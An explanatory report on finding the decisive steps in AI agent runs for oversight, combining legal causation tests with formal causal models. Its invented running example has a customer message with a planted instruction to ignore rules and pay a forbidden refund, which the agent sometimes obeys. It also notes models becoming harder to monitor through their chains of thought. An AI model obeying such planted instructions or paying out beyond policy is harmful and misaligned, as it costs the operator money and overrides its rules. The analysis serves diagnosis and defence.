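# Locating the decisive moments in a language model's output for targeted oversight

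## What is a decisive moment in a model's output?

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act, for instance by searching a database or paying out money. When a model or agent gives a wrong answer or does harm, its output may run to thousands of words, much of which had little bearing on the failure. A decisive moment is a word, sentence or action in the output on which the result depended. Researchers looking for these moments borrow from lawyers, who have long had to say what caused a particular injury, and from philosophers who define causation for single events. Unlike courts, researchers can also run experiments. They can return a model to an earlier point in its text and let it continue from there, as many times as the budget allows.

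Locating the decisive moments in an agent's run helps developers find out where it went wrong. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes tracing the steps by hand as prohibitively expensive and prone to inconsistency. A diagnosis can also help an agent succeed on a second attempt. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) turned the diagnosis of each failed run into guidance and ran the same task again, which raised success by 10.8% on average. The diagnosis can also supply a training signal, as *HPFA* (2026) mentions, because reinforcement learning (training by reward) works better when the reward reaches the step that earned it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) counts establishing what happened after an incident as part of oversight. It also describes the usual way of monitoring agents, in which one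 AI agent reviews another's actions and reasoning so as to stop it before it does harm. If only a few points in a run matter, the reviewer might study those and skim the rest, at a lower cost.

### How a model writes

Models write in tokens, units that may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Given the text so far, the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A formula known as the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

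$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, which the operator sets. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the cycle with the longer text.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example in which a customer-support agent has only four possible next tokens. At temperature $T=1$, the agent looks up the order with probability 0.637, escalates the case with probability 0.202, asks a clarifying question with probability 0.142 and denies the request with probability 0.019. The probability of a lookup rises to 0.869 at $T=0.5$ and falls to 0.453 at $T=2$. An operator can avoid random sampling by always choosing the most likely token. With ordinary sampling at $T=1$, though, more than a third of runs on the same request begin with something other than a lookup.

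Each token becomes part of the input for the next one, so a small chance difference can affect much of the later text. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that answers a question about the British head of state and begins by noting the current year. If it happens to write 2021, it goes on to name Queen Elizabeth; if it writes 2024, it names King Charles. By the time the model reaches the name, the choice is close to certain. Anyone who measured the model's confidence only at that point would miss that the answer was still open a few words earlier.

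Many current models write out their reasoning at length before they answer or act. This text, called the chain of thought, is sampled token by token like the rest of the output. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argued that overseers can read it for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warned that this opportunity may be fragile. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5.5 models show outside users only a summary, while Anthropic offers a mode that returns the raw text. Even the raw text may not contain all the reasoning. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reported that safety researchers believe OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expect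 models to become harder to monitor this way as they scale.

### Runs and outcomes

A model working as an agent writes a request to use a tool, software carries out the request and appends the result, and the model reads the result and writes again. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) calls the full record of reasoning, actions and tool results a trajectory, and notes that trajectories that resolve a software issue often exceed 40 steps. This report calls a trajectory a run. Part of a run comes from outside the model. For example, a database determines what a lookup returns, and the model controls only whether the lookup happens and how the result is used.

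To look for the cause of an outcome, we first need to define the outcome and decide how to judge whether it occurred. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing such systems, defines the outcome as the final state of the environment. If an agent says it has booked a flight, for example, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The guide describes three kinds of grader. Rules written in code are fast, cheap and reproducible, but may reject valid results that their writer did not foresee. A second language model can handle open-ended output, but its verdicts vary and need calibrating against human ones. Human graders remain the standard of quality, but they are slow and expensive. In *Causal Agent Replay*, which presents a tool for rerunning failed agent runs from chosen steps, Shah (2026) prefers rules for any result that needs to be trusted, because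 a judging model adds noise.

The choice of outcome matters because a step can decide one outcome and have no effect on another. For example, a confirmation email determines whether a customer receives a false statement about a refund, but it does not affect whether the shop has already paid it.

### Outcome probability

Take a finished run and pick a point in it. Keep everything up to that point, discard the rest, and let the model write on to the end. One such continuation is a rollout, and drawing many of them from the same point is resampling. The share of rollouts that end in the outcome of interest is an estimate of the outcome probability at that point:

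$$p_t = \Pr(Y = 1 \mid x_{\le t})$$

$Y$ is 1 if the grader finds that the outcome occurred, and $x_{\le t}$ is the whole run up to point $t$, including tool results. $p_t$ is specific to the model and its settings, so a different temperature would give a different $p_t$ for the same text. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) defines the same quantity for problems with a known answer, as the chance of a correct answer given the reasoning so far, and calls it the potential.

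Estimates of $p_t$ are noisy. With $S$ independent rollouts, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/S}$, so for a true value of 0.85 it is about 8 percentage points at 20 rollouts and 2.5 at 200. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) found that the noise does shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{S}$ on multiple-choice questions. With hundreds of rollouts at each position, the curve of outcome probabilities along a text was flat or slowly drifting almost everywhere, with sudden jumps at a few places. A token or sentence at which the curve jumps is a forking point. With only 20 rollouts, it was hard to tell a real jump from sampling noise. Precise estimates also require many tokens. The main dataset, a hundred questions put to two small models, took 1.77 billion. The texts were short, so the flat-then-jump pattern may not carry over to long agent runs.

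One property of $p_t$ follows from its definition. The probability at any point already averages over everything the model might write next:

$$p_t = \sum_w \Pr(w \mid x_{\le t})\; p_{t+1}(w)$$

where $w$ runs over the possible next steps and $p_{t+1}(w)$ is the outcome probability once the model has written $w$. If the probability jumps up along one continuation, it must fall along others by enough to balance the jump. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, prove this for the probability that a chain of thought will end in a correct answer, which they name the "verdict": nobody who knows it exactly can predict whether its next move will be up or down.

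This balance holds across all the runs that could have followed, but investigators usually look only at failures. In a failed run, the probability of failure starts below 1 and ends at 1, so it has to rise at some point, even if nothing remarkable happened. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* describes the same effect for success: among chains that end in the right answer, each token on average raises the probability of a right answer. A rise is therefore expected in any run chosen because it failed, but where it occurs and whether it happens all at once are informative.

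### An invented example: the wrongful refund

This example and its numbers are invented, but the setting resembles one that Shah uses. A shop runs a customer-service agent. A customer's message contains a planted instruction telling the agent to ignore its rules and pay a full refund, which the shop's policy forbids for this kind of order. The agent reads the message and then takes four steps.

| Point in the run | What the agent does | Probability of a wrongful refund afterwards |
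|---|---|---|
| Before step 1 | Has read the message | 0.10 |
| Step 1 | Looks up the order | 0.10 |
| Step 2 | Writes that it will grant the refund | 0.85 |
| Step 3 | Calls the refund tool | 1.00 |
| Step 4 | Sends a confirmation to the customer | 1.00 |

The outcome is that the shop's records contain a payment the policy forbids, and a simple rule can check for it. Suppose there are enough rollouts at each point to make the noise negligible.

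With the planted instruction in its context, the agent still avoids the wrongful refund nine times in ten, and the lookup doesn't change that. The sentence at step 2 then raises the probability of the refund by 0.75, from 0.10 to 0.85. The averaging rule limits how common such a sentence can be. If the model writes it with probability $a$, then $0.85a$ cannot exceed the 0.10 that held just before, so $a$ is at most about 0.12. The agent therefore writes such a sentence in no more than about one run in eight. Even after it does, 15% of rollouts end without a refund, perhaps because the agent rereads the policy and reverses itself. Once the agent has called the tool, the refund has been issued, and the wording of the confirmation cannot undo it.

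### Three senses of "decisive"

People who ask for the decisive step of this run may want any of three things.

They may want the step that made the difference, which is step 2, where most of the change in probability occurred. This is close to the but-for test, which courts use to decide whether the result would have happened without the event, except that here the answer is a change in probability. Shah makes the same point about a support agent that pays a refund, arguing that it is a mistake to blame the tool call because it only carries out what the agent decided one step earlier.

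They may instead want the point of commitment, the last step at which redrawing the model's choice could still alter the outcome. Huo and colleagues have this in mind when they ask at what point a failure became inevitable. (Zhou and colleagues use "commitment" for something else, the chance that the answer a model would give if stopped at once is correct.) In the refund case, the point of commitment is step 3. If the agent's choice is redrawn there, keeping the sentence from step 2, the shop still has a 15% chance of avoiding the loss, but if step 4 is redrawn it has none. Step 3 is the step that matters to anyone who wants to block the payment, because a check must run before the tool call to prevent the loss rather than just report it. The location depends on the shop as well as on the model. If the shop had given the agent a tool for cancelling refunds, the point of commitment could have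 moved to step 4 with no change to what the agent wrote in the first three steps.

Or they may want the step at which the problem became visible, which depends on who is watching. A reviewer with the full text can see trouble at step 2, and a suspicious one might have spotted the planted instruction before the agent did anything. Someone who has only the log of tool calls learns of the problem at step 3, and a manager who reads only the messages sent to customers learns of it at step 4. For that manager, the three senses refer to three different steps. If an agent called the refund tool immediately, without writing anything first, all three would refer to the same step for anyone watching the log.

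Of the three, visibility is the easiest to mistake for the others, because a step that looks bad draws attention whether or not it had any effect. Zhou and colleagues took 90 points where a small model working on mathematics problems already held the correct answer, and inserted a sentence into its reasoning that announced an error and gave a wrong answer. The model was right only 32.2% of the time when made to answer immediately, but 93.6% of the time when allowed to continue, compared with 94.4% from the same points without the insertion. A reader would surely have marked the inserted sentence as the place where the reasoning went wrong, yet it hardly changed the probability that the model would end up right.

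The same is largely true of agents' own mistakes. Qi and colleagues counted 381 local errors in 50 failed runs, between seven and eight per run, but only one error in each run was critical, meaning it caused the failure. Of the other 331, the agents later repaired 205, and another 22 were never repaired but had no effect on later steps. The critical error is not necessarily the first or last in the run, so a reviewer who stops at the first visible mistake may well have found one that the agent later fixed.

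## What do the legal tests count as a cause?

Courts also deal with mistakes that did not affect the outcome. On the morning of 1 January 1966, three nightwatchmen went to a London hospital and told a nurse that they had been vomiting since drinking tea three hours earlier. The doctor on duty did not see them, and told the nurse by telephone to send them home to their own doctors. One of the men, Mr Barnett, died of arsenic poisoning about five hours later, and his widow sued. In Barnett v Chelsea & Kensington Hospital Management Committee, the judge found the hospital negligent but not liable for the death, because Barnett would have had little or no chance of receiving the antidote in time even if the doctor had admitted him.

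The judge was applying the but-for test, under which an event is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. Courts rarely know for certain what would have happened, so they also need a standard of proof. According to an article in the Law Gazette, a patient in an English medical case must show that proper care would more likely than not have led to a better result, so losing a smaller chance of recovery is not enough.

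### Cause in fact and proximate cause

The but-for test settles only part of what a court needs to decide. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, English-speaking courts conventionally look for both a cause in fact and a proximate cause. A cause in fact is something that helped to bring about the harm, and courts usually identify it with the but-for test. A proximate cause, or legal cause, is a cause in fact for which it is right to hold the defendant responsible.

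The factual requirement stops courts from making people pay for harm that would have happened anyway, as in Barnett's case, and the legal requirement keeps liability from extending without end. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* gives the example of a doctor who negligently fails to prescribe an effective contraceptive. The child conceived as a result later commits a murder. The victim would have lived but for the doctor's mistake, yet nobody thinks the doctor should be liable for the killing.

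The rules on proximate cause are much less precise than the but-for test. Judges say the harm must not be too remote, coincidental or unforeseeable, or come about by too freakish a route, and these phrases do not all mean the same thing. Lawyers also disagree about what kind of question proximate cause is. *Proximate Cause Explained* describes an old debate between formalists, who thought judges were describing a fact, and legal realists, who thought the judges were making disguised judgements about responsibility.

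One of the clearer rules is that a defendant may escape liability if someone else's intervening act "breaks the chain" between the defendant's conduct and the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the usual conditions. The other person must act voluntarily and with great culpability, usually by intending the harm, and must not be acting on a motive the defendant supplied. They must also be a responsible agent, which rules out small children and people who are insane or very drunk.

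The High Court of Australia considered both intervening acts and the but-for test in March v Stramare (1991). At about one in the morning, a driver had parked a truck along the centre line of a six-lane road with its hazard lights on. March, who was drunk and speeding, drove into the back of it. The crash would not have happened without the parked truck or without March's driving, so both were but-for causes. The trial judge assigned 30% of the responsibility to the truck driver and his employer and 70% to March. An appeal court then held that March's negligence alone was to blame, but the High Court restored the original decision, holding that March's drunken driving was not an intervening act that excused the truck driver. Justice Deane reasoned that anyone who leaves a truck in the middle of a road owes a duty of care even to drunk motorists.

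All five judges agreed on the result but disagreed about the test. Chief Justice Mason, with the support of a majority, held that the but-for test was useful but not exclusive, and that courts must also rely on common sense and value judgements. Edelman (2015), in *Understanding Causation and Attribution of Responsibility*, sets out the three kinds of case that troubled Mason. The first was coincidence, as when a tree falls on a speeding taxi that would have been elsewhere if the driver had kept to the limit. The other two were intervening acts and harm with two causes, each sufficient on its own. An Australian judgment quoted in Hearsay's *The shifting of onus fallacy* similarly treats the but-for test as a good way to rule causes out but an inadequate way to rule them in.

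Justice McHugh wanted to keep but-for as the only test of causation and to treat any further limit openly as a rule about responsibility. Edelman, also a judge, agrees. Edelman argues that common sense can't be widely shared if two courts can reach opposite results on the facts of March's crash. Edelman also thinks coincidences and intervening acts don't count against the but-for test, because they concern how far liability should extend, not what caused the harm. Australian legislators have since moved back towards the but-for test, while leaving room for exceptions.

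### Two fires

Overdetermination, where a harm has more than one sufficient cause, is a harder problem for the but-for test. Suppose one person carelessly starts a fire north of a house and another starts one to the south. The fires reach the house together and burn it down, and either would have done so alone. Without the northern fire, the southern fire would still have destroyed the house, so the northern fire is not a but-for cause. By the same reasoning, neither is the southern fire. The test therefore implies that neither fire caused the destruction, a conclusion that courts reject.

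The case becomes one of preemption if the fires arrive at different times. Suppose the northern fire burns the house to the ground, and the southern fire reaches the ashes ten minutes later. The but-for test again counts neither fire as a cause, although almost everyone would say that the northern fire alone destroyed the house.

One way to fix the test is to describe the outcome more precisely. The commentary to the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes, recommends asking whether the harm would have occurred exactly as it did. If the northern fire arrived first, the house would have burned later without it, so the northern fire counts as a cause. If the fires arrived together, the house would probably have burned a little differently with only one of them, so both probably count. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that, with a fine enough description,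 everything seems to become a cause of everything else. Defining the outcome as the exact text of a language model's answer carries the same risk, since almost any earlier change in wording will alter that text.

Another option is to stop requiring necessity. The American Law Institute, in its first two summaries of US injury law, told courts to ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in producing the harm. Each of the two fires is clearly substantial, so each is a cause. But the test leaves "substantial" undefined. Weigand (2019), in *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*, quotes the legal scholar Dobbs calling it "not so much a test as an incantation". Weigand warns that courts now use the phrase so widely that they may find causation where the defendant's conduct was neither necessary nor sufficient for the harm.

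Small differences in such phrases can matter in court. The Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Nette* (2001) concerned a 95-year-old widow who suffocated after a robber left her tied up on her bed. All nine judges upheld the conviction for second-degree murder, but they split five to four over what judges should tell juries about causation. The majority preferred "significant contributing cause". The minority wanted to keep "not trivial or insignificant", because they thought "significant" implied a closer connection. For the kind of first-degree murder with which prosecutors had charged Nette, the majority required a still greater contribution, reasoning that the heavier penalty calls for more blame. The causal threshold therefore depends on the seriousness of the verdict, even when the facts of the death are the same.

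### INUS and NESS

The philosopher John Mackie proposed a more exact definition in 1965. In his example, a short circuit sets fire to a house. The short circuit is insufficient by itself, because it needs flammable material nearby. The two together are sufficient to burn the house down, and the short circuit is a necessary part of that combination because the material would not catch fire unaided. The combination is unnecessary, since lightning or arson could also burn the house down. Mackie called the short circuit an INUS condition, which is an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of an *unnecessary* but *sufficient* condition.

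In law, Hart and Honoré developed much the same idea in a book first published in 1959, and Richard Wright refined it in 1985 as the test of a "necessary element of a sufficient set", or NESS. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* calls the two versions largely identical. Under the NESS test, an event is a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. Wright and Puppe (2024), in *Causation*, trace the approach back to John Stuart Mill and say it requires only "weak" necessity. The but-for test is stricter because it requires a cause to be necessary for the outcome itself.

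To apply the test to the two fires that arrive together:

1. List conditions that actually held. The northern fire reached the house, the southern fire reached the house, the house was made of wood, and nobody put the fires out.
2. Pick a set of these that is sufficient without the southern fire. The northern fire, the wooden house and the absence of firefighters will do.
3. Take the northern fire out of that set. A wooden house with no firefighters around does not burn down by itself, so the northern fire was necessary to the set and is a cause.
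4. Do the same for the southern fire, this time leaving the northern fire out of the set. The southern fire is a cause too.

In the but-for test, we imagine the world without the northern fire, but with the southern fire still burning. In the NESS test, we remove the northern fire only from the chosen set. If we had put both fires into that set at step 2, neither would have been necessary for the set to be sufficient, so the test works only if we can leave one out.

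Now suppose the southern fire arrives ten minutes late. It could burn the house down only if the house were still standing by then. The house was not, and the set can include only things that actually happened. So the southern fire has no suitable set, and only the northern fire is a cause.

### What does "sufficient" mean?

The answer for the late fire depends on including the fact that the house was still standing in the set of conditions. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, objects that the NESS test does not define "sufficient", and so gives no clear reason to include such conditions. Halpern uses an example of Wright's in which Paula poisons Victoria's tea and Victoria drinks it, but Sharon shoots her dead before the poison acts. The poisoning should not count as a cause of the death. Wright explains this by saying that the poisoned tea is a cause only if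 Victoria was alive when the poison took effect. But Halpern argues that the poisoning and the drinking are already sufficient for Victoria's death, because either she lives long enough for the poison to kill her or she is already dead.

If the set does need more conditions, it is also unclear where to stop. Victoria must not be immune to the poison, and nobody must have given her an antidote in time. We could add absences like these indefinitely.

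Wright had already offered part of a reply in *Once More into the Bramble Bush* (2001), which distinguishes causal sufficiency from merely analytical or empirical sufficiency. Roughly, causally sufficient conditions bring an outcome about, while the other kinds only guarantee that it will occur. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, judged that no critic had undermined the core of Wright's theory. Halpern's own solution is to define sufficiency within a structural causal model, a set of variables and equations, and to require that a set of conditions remain sufficient when we add other facts that held at the time. Later formal versions of NESS can therefore supply the definition that the verbal test lacks, but Sarmiento, Bourgne and Ganascia (2025), in *Formalising Overdetermination in a Labelled Transition System*, report that experts still disagree about what counts as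 the cause in overdetermined cases.

### The refund case

In the invented refund case, the probability of a wrongful refund was 0.10 after the agent read the planted instruction and 0.85 after it wrote down its decision. To apply the legal tests, we also need the probability that the same agent pays a wrongful refund when given the same message without the planted instruction. We assume it is 0.001.

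| Event | But-for test | NESS test | Proximate cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | Cause | Cause, if the set includes the random draws | Probably, for the person who planted it |
| Decision to refund | Cause | Cause, if the set includes the random draws | Probably not an intervening act |
| Tool call | Depends on what replaces it | Cause | Only the means by which the loss occurred |

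The refund would almost certainly not have happened without the planted instruction, so the instruction is a but-for cause, even though the agent usually resists it. The test should remove only the instruction. Removing the whole message would also have prevented the refund, but then the innocent parts of the message would count as causes too. Courts also have to decide how to describe the event they are testing. Law360's *Distinction between factual, legal causation at heart of Mennonite-buggy-car crash appeal* reports that Canadian courts are split on this over fatal crashes involving impaired drivers. Courts in Alberta, British Columbia and the Yukon ask whether the driver, not necessarily the impairment, was the significant cause of the death. Ontario's courts have not followed them.

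The decision to refund also passes the but-for test. If we redrew the agent's choice at that step, the probability of a refund would be 0.10, so the loss would probably not have happened.

Whether the tool call is a but-for cause depends on what we put in its place. If we block the call and end the run, the shop keeps its money, so the call passes the test. If we redraw the agent's choice while keeping its written decision, the agent still pays out 85% of the time, so on the balance of probabilities the loss would have happened anyway and the call fails the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same ambiguity in cases where a defendant destroys a life preserver and a sailor then drowns. When we imagine that the defendant did not destroy the life preserver, we can picture it intact or destroyed by the heavy seas instead.

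The tool call passes the NESS test because the call and a working payment system are together sufficient for the refund, and the payment system alone is not. The written decision is more difficult because it leads to a refund only 85% of the time. To make it part of a sufficient set, we can add the random numbers that the software used to pick the later tokens. The decision, the rest of the context, the model and those numbers together guarantee the tool call, and without the decision the other conditions do not. We can count the planted instruction as a cause in the same way, by including the random numbers for the whole run.

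The NESS test has an advantage with models that it lacks with people. Critics cited in the earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry say that the test needs reliable generalisations about what follows from what, and that human decisions don't conform to any. But a developer can, in principle, repeat a model's decision exactly by recording and reusing its random numbers.

To find a proximate cause, a court would look for a person or a body such as a company or state, because only these can be legally responsible, even when an animal, a vehicle or a fire did the damage. The agent's decision came after the planted instruction, but it would probably not count as an intervening act, because the agent is not a responsible person and the instruction prompted the refund. Whoever planted the instruction would remain liable. A court might still reduce the shop's compensation if the shop had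 let an agent that reads strangers' messages pay out money unchecked, much as March bore most of the responsibility for his own injuries.

### Liability and diagnosis

Courts use these tests to decide whether a particular person should pay damages or go to prison. The but-for test establishes whether the defendant made a difference. The substantial-factor and NESS tests let courts hold each of two fire-setters liable, and proximate cause limits how far liability extends. The Supreme Court of Canada explained that the question in a homicide trial is whether the accused caused the death, not "who or what" did. A developer investigating a failed run has no accused and needs to find out who or what caused the failure.

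Proximate cause is therefore the least useful part for diagnosing a machine. Its rules about intention, culpability and foreseeability help to identify who should answer for a loss, but not which step to change. The standard of proof does not carry over well either. Suppose a warning in the agent's instructions would have prevented the refund in 30% of runs. A court that required proof on the balance of probabilities would find that the missing warning did not cause the loss, but a developer would still want to add it. Some courts in effect apply a looser test and ask whether the harm would have been less likely without the defendant's act, which is closer to measuring an outcome probability.

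Other legal rules exist partly because courts cannot rerun a decision. In Edgington v Fitzmaurice, a man lent money to a company because of both false statements in its prospectus and his own mistaken belief. The court found it enough that the false statements were part of the cause, and did not ask whether he would have made the loan without them. Edelman notes that judges in the earliest such cases thought it impossible to weigh one reason against another in someone's mind, but doubts that this is always impossible. A developer can rerun a model's decision without one of the reasons by deleting it from the context and drawing new rollouts.

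Wright thinks each fire is a cause, and Edelman thinks neither is. A court could hold both fire-setters liable on either view, but on Edelman's it would be applying a separate legal rule, which needs its own justification. The but-for result that courts find absurd is still useful for prevention, because putting out one fire would not have saved the house. Likewise, if a customer's message contained two planted instructions, each enough to make the agent pay, deleting one would not protect the shop. But a developer who relied on the but-for test alone would conclude that neither instruction mattered, and might leave both in place.

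## How do formal definitions pick out the actual cause?

Whoever applies the legal tests has to decide what to imagine in place of the event and which conditions belong in a "sufficient" set. Since about 2000, computer scientists and philosophers have tried to make this more precise by writing each case as a small set of equations and defining a cause in terms of them. This still takes judgement, but most of it now goes into choosing the equations, which other people can see and object to.

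### Structural causal models

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published the most influential definition of this kind in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Their paper *Causes and Explanations* uses a structural causal model to describe a case. The model's exogenous variables represent the background, which is taken as given. Every other variable is endogenous, meaning that an equation determines its value from the values of other variables.

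In the standard example, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Both have perfect aim. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle, and Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. This is a case of preemption, like the fire that reaches a house already in ashes. The model has five variables, each equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not: Suzy throws ($ST$), Billy throws ($BT$), Suzy's rock hits the bottle ($SH$), Billy's rock hits the intact bottle ($BH$), and the bottle shatters ($BS$). The background settles that both children throw. The other equations are

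$$SH = ST, \qquad BH = BT \land \lnot SH, \qquad BS = SH \lor BH$$

where $\land$ means "and", $\lor$ means "or" and $\lnot$ means "not". Suzy's rock hits if she throws it. Billy's hits if he throws it and Suzy's has not already hit. The bottle shatters if either rock hits. With $ST = BT = 1$, we get $SH = 1$, then $BH = 0$, then $BS = 1$.

These equations work like assignments in a computer program: the right-hand side determines the left, but not the reverse. To find out what would have happened if Suzy's rock had missed, we replace the equation for $SH$ with $SH = 0$ and solve the equations again. This replacement, called an intervention, affects what comes later (Billy's rock now hits) but not what came earlier (Suzy still threw). The definitions below also assume that the equations contain no loops, so that they always have exactly one solution. Generated text meets this condition because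 earlier words never depend on later ones.

Halpern and Pearl define causes with equations that already say what affects what. They argue that this isn't circular, because the equations express general knowledge, such as that rocks break bottles, while the question is what broke one particular bottle.

### Halpern's 2015 definition

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified the definition, and this version is still in use. Write $M$ for the model, $\vec{u}$ for the background values and $\varphi$ for the outcome. The expression $(M,\vec{u}) \models \varphi$ means that the outcome occurs in that model with that background, and square brackets contain any interventions. Then $\vec{X} = \vec{x}$, which may be one event or several together, is an actual cause of $\varphi$ if it meets three conditions:

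- AC1: The candidate and the outcome both really happened, so $(M,\vec{u}) \models (\vec{X} = \vec{x}) \land \varphi$ holds.
- AC2: There is a set $\vec{W}$ of other variables, with actual values $\vec{w}$, and some alternative values $\vec{x}'$ for the candidate, for which $[\vec{X} \leftarrow \vec{x}', \vec{W} \leftarrow \vec{w}]\lnot\varphi$ is true in $(M,\vec{u})$. If we change the candidate while freezing the variables in $\vec{W}$ at the values they really had, the outcome does not occur.
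- AC3: $\vec{X}$ is minimal, so no smaller part of it satisfies AC1 and AC2. Without this condition, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping it and sneezing would also count as a cause.

If we freeze nothing, AC2 is the but-for test. Any single event that passes that test is therefore also a cause under this definition, and freezing lets us find causes that the test misses. The table shows what the equations give for the bottle.

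| Change we make | Suzy's rock hits | Billy's rock hits | Bottle shatters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw, and we freeze $BH$ at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Billy does not throw | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suzy's throw fails the but-for test, because without it Billy's rock would have hit the bottle. But Billy's rock did not actually hit, so AC2 lets us hold $BH$ at 0. If we then remove Suzy's throw, the bottle stays intact, so her throw is a cause.

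Billy's throw is not a cause. Without it, the bottle still shatters, even if we hold other variables at their actual values, because Suzy threw and her rock hit. Setting $SH$ to 0 as well would keep the bottle intact, but *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) notes that the definition forbids this because the actual value of $SH$ is 1.

Unlike the 2015 version, the 2001 and 2005 versions allowed us to change other variables to values they never had, for example by supposing that Billy had not thrown. They then needed an extra condition to stop Billy's throw from qualifying as a cause in the same way, and they still produced some odd results. In one example, a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B fires it, or if C shoots. A loads the gun, B does not fire, and C kills the prisoner. Under the 2001 version, A's loading the gun is a cause of the death, because it would have mattered if B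 had fired and C had not. Under the 2015 version it is not a cause, because we cannot suppose either of those things.

The verdict on Suzy depends on having variables for the two hits. If we leave them out and write $BS = ST \lor BT$, the model doesn't distinguish the two children. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, accepts that two people may agree on the definition and still disagree about the cause because they prefer different models. Halpern considers this an advantage because lawyers already argue about which description of events is better.

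### Two fires as a joint cause

When the northern and southern fires from the previous section reach the house together, the equation is $H = N \lor S$. Removing the northern fire leaves $H = 1$, whether or not the southern fire is frozen at its actual value. The northern fire is therefore not a cause on its own, and by symmetry neither is the southern one. Removing both saves the house, and no smaller change would, so AC3 is satisfied and the two fires together are the cause. Halpern calls each fire "part of a cause".

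This falls between Wright's view that each fire is a cause and Edelman's view that neither is. It also separates this case from one in which the wood is so wet that it takes both fires to burn the house. The equation is then $H = N \land S$, and each fire is a cause in its own right. Under the two earlier versions of the definition, the answer was the same in both cases.

The joint verdict is more useful to someone trying to prevent a repeat. For the message with two planted instructions, the definition identifies the pair as the cause, and the developer has to delete both.

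Here too, the result depends on the choice of variables. Suppose we add three variables recording whether the house burned from the northern fire only, the southern fire only, or both. We can freeze "southern fire only" at its actual value of 0. If we then remove the northern fire, the house does not burn, so the northern fire is a cause by itself. By the same reasoning, so is the southern fire. But if we add only the variable for "southern fire only", the northern fire becomes the sole cause and the southern fire is not even part of one. Halpern defends these results by saying that anyone who includes such variables must care how the house burned. That seems reasonable for the first model, but the second gives different answers for two fires that played identical parts, because it adds a variable for only one of them.

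In another of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant in a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, each company is a cause. If it takes 50, the two are a joint cause. If it takes 80, only A is a cause, because A dumped enough to kill the fish on its own and B did not. Halpern concedes that the law would typically hold B partly responsible as well.

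### Degree of responsibility

All these verdicts are yes or no. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a scale. If an event is a cause, its degree of responsibility is

$$\frac{1}{N+1}$$

where $N$ is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that event. If it is not a cause, its degree is 0.

Suppose a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. No single vote made the difference. But if five voters had chosen the other candidate, the result would have been 6–5, and any one of the remaining six could have reversed it by switching. So $N = 5$, and each of the 11 voters has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the actual result is 6–5, each of the six voters who chose the winner has a degree of 1, and the other five have 0. If it is 1001–0, each voter's degree is 1/501.

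Chockler and Halpern built the scale on the 2001 definition, which counts each of the 11 voters as a cause. Under the 2015 definition, no single voter is a cause, but any six together are a cause. Dividing the responsibility equally among the six again gives each voter 1/6.

Chockler and Halpern give Suzy a degree of responsibility of 1/2 for the shattered bottle and Billy 0. Suzy's 1/2 comes from one change, supposing that Billy did not throw. But the bottle also depends on Suzy if $BH$ is held at 0, its actual value. This requires no change, so it would give her a degree of 1. Chockler and Halpern suggest ruling this scenario out, because in it Billy throws with perfect aim and still misses. The 2015 definition, however, relies on the same scenario to count Suzy's throw as a cause.

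The more backup an event had, the lower its degree of responsibility, which can mislead an investigation. Suppose an attacker plants the same instruction in three documents and an agent reads all three, when any one would have been enough. Each copy has a degree of only 1/3, so a developer who ranked events by degree of responsibility would put the attack below any minor formatting choice on which the outcome happened to depend.

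Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which is a person's expected degree of responsibility given what they knew. If ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows which, the one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. Each has a degree of blame of 1/10 because each had a one in ten chance of having the live bullets.

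### The switch

In the philosopher Ned Hall's example, an engineer flips a railway switch and sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, and the train arrives at the same time and in the same manner as it would have on the left-hand track. According to Beckers (2026), in *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*, the majority view is that flipping the switch did not cause the arrival.

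Halpern's definition can give either answer. If one variable records which track the train takes, the train arrives whatever its value, and the flip is not a cause. But we could instead use separate variables for "went right" and "went left":

$$R = F, \qquad L = \lnot F, \qquad A = R \lor L$$

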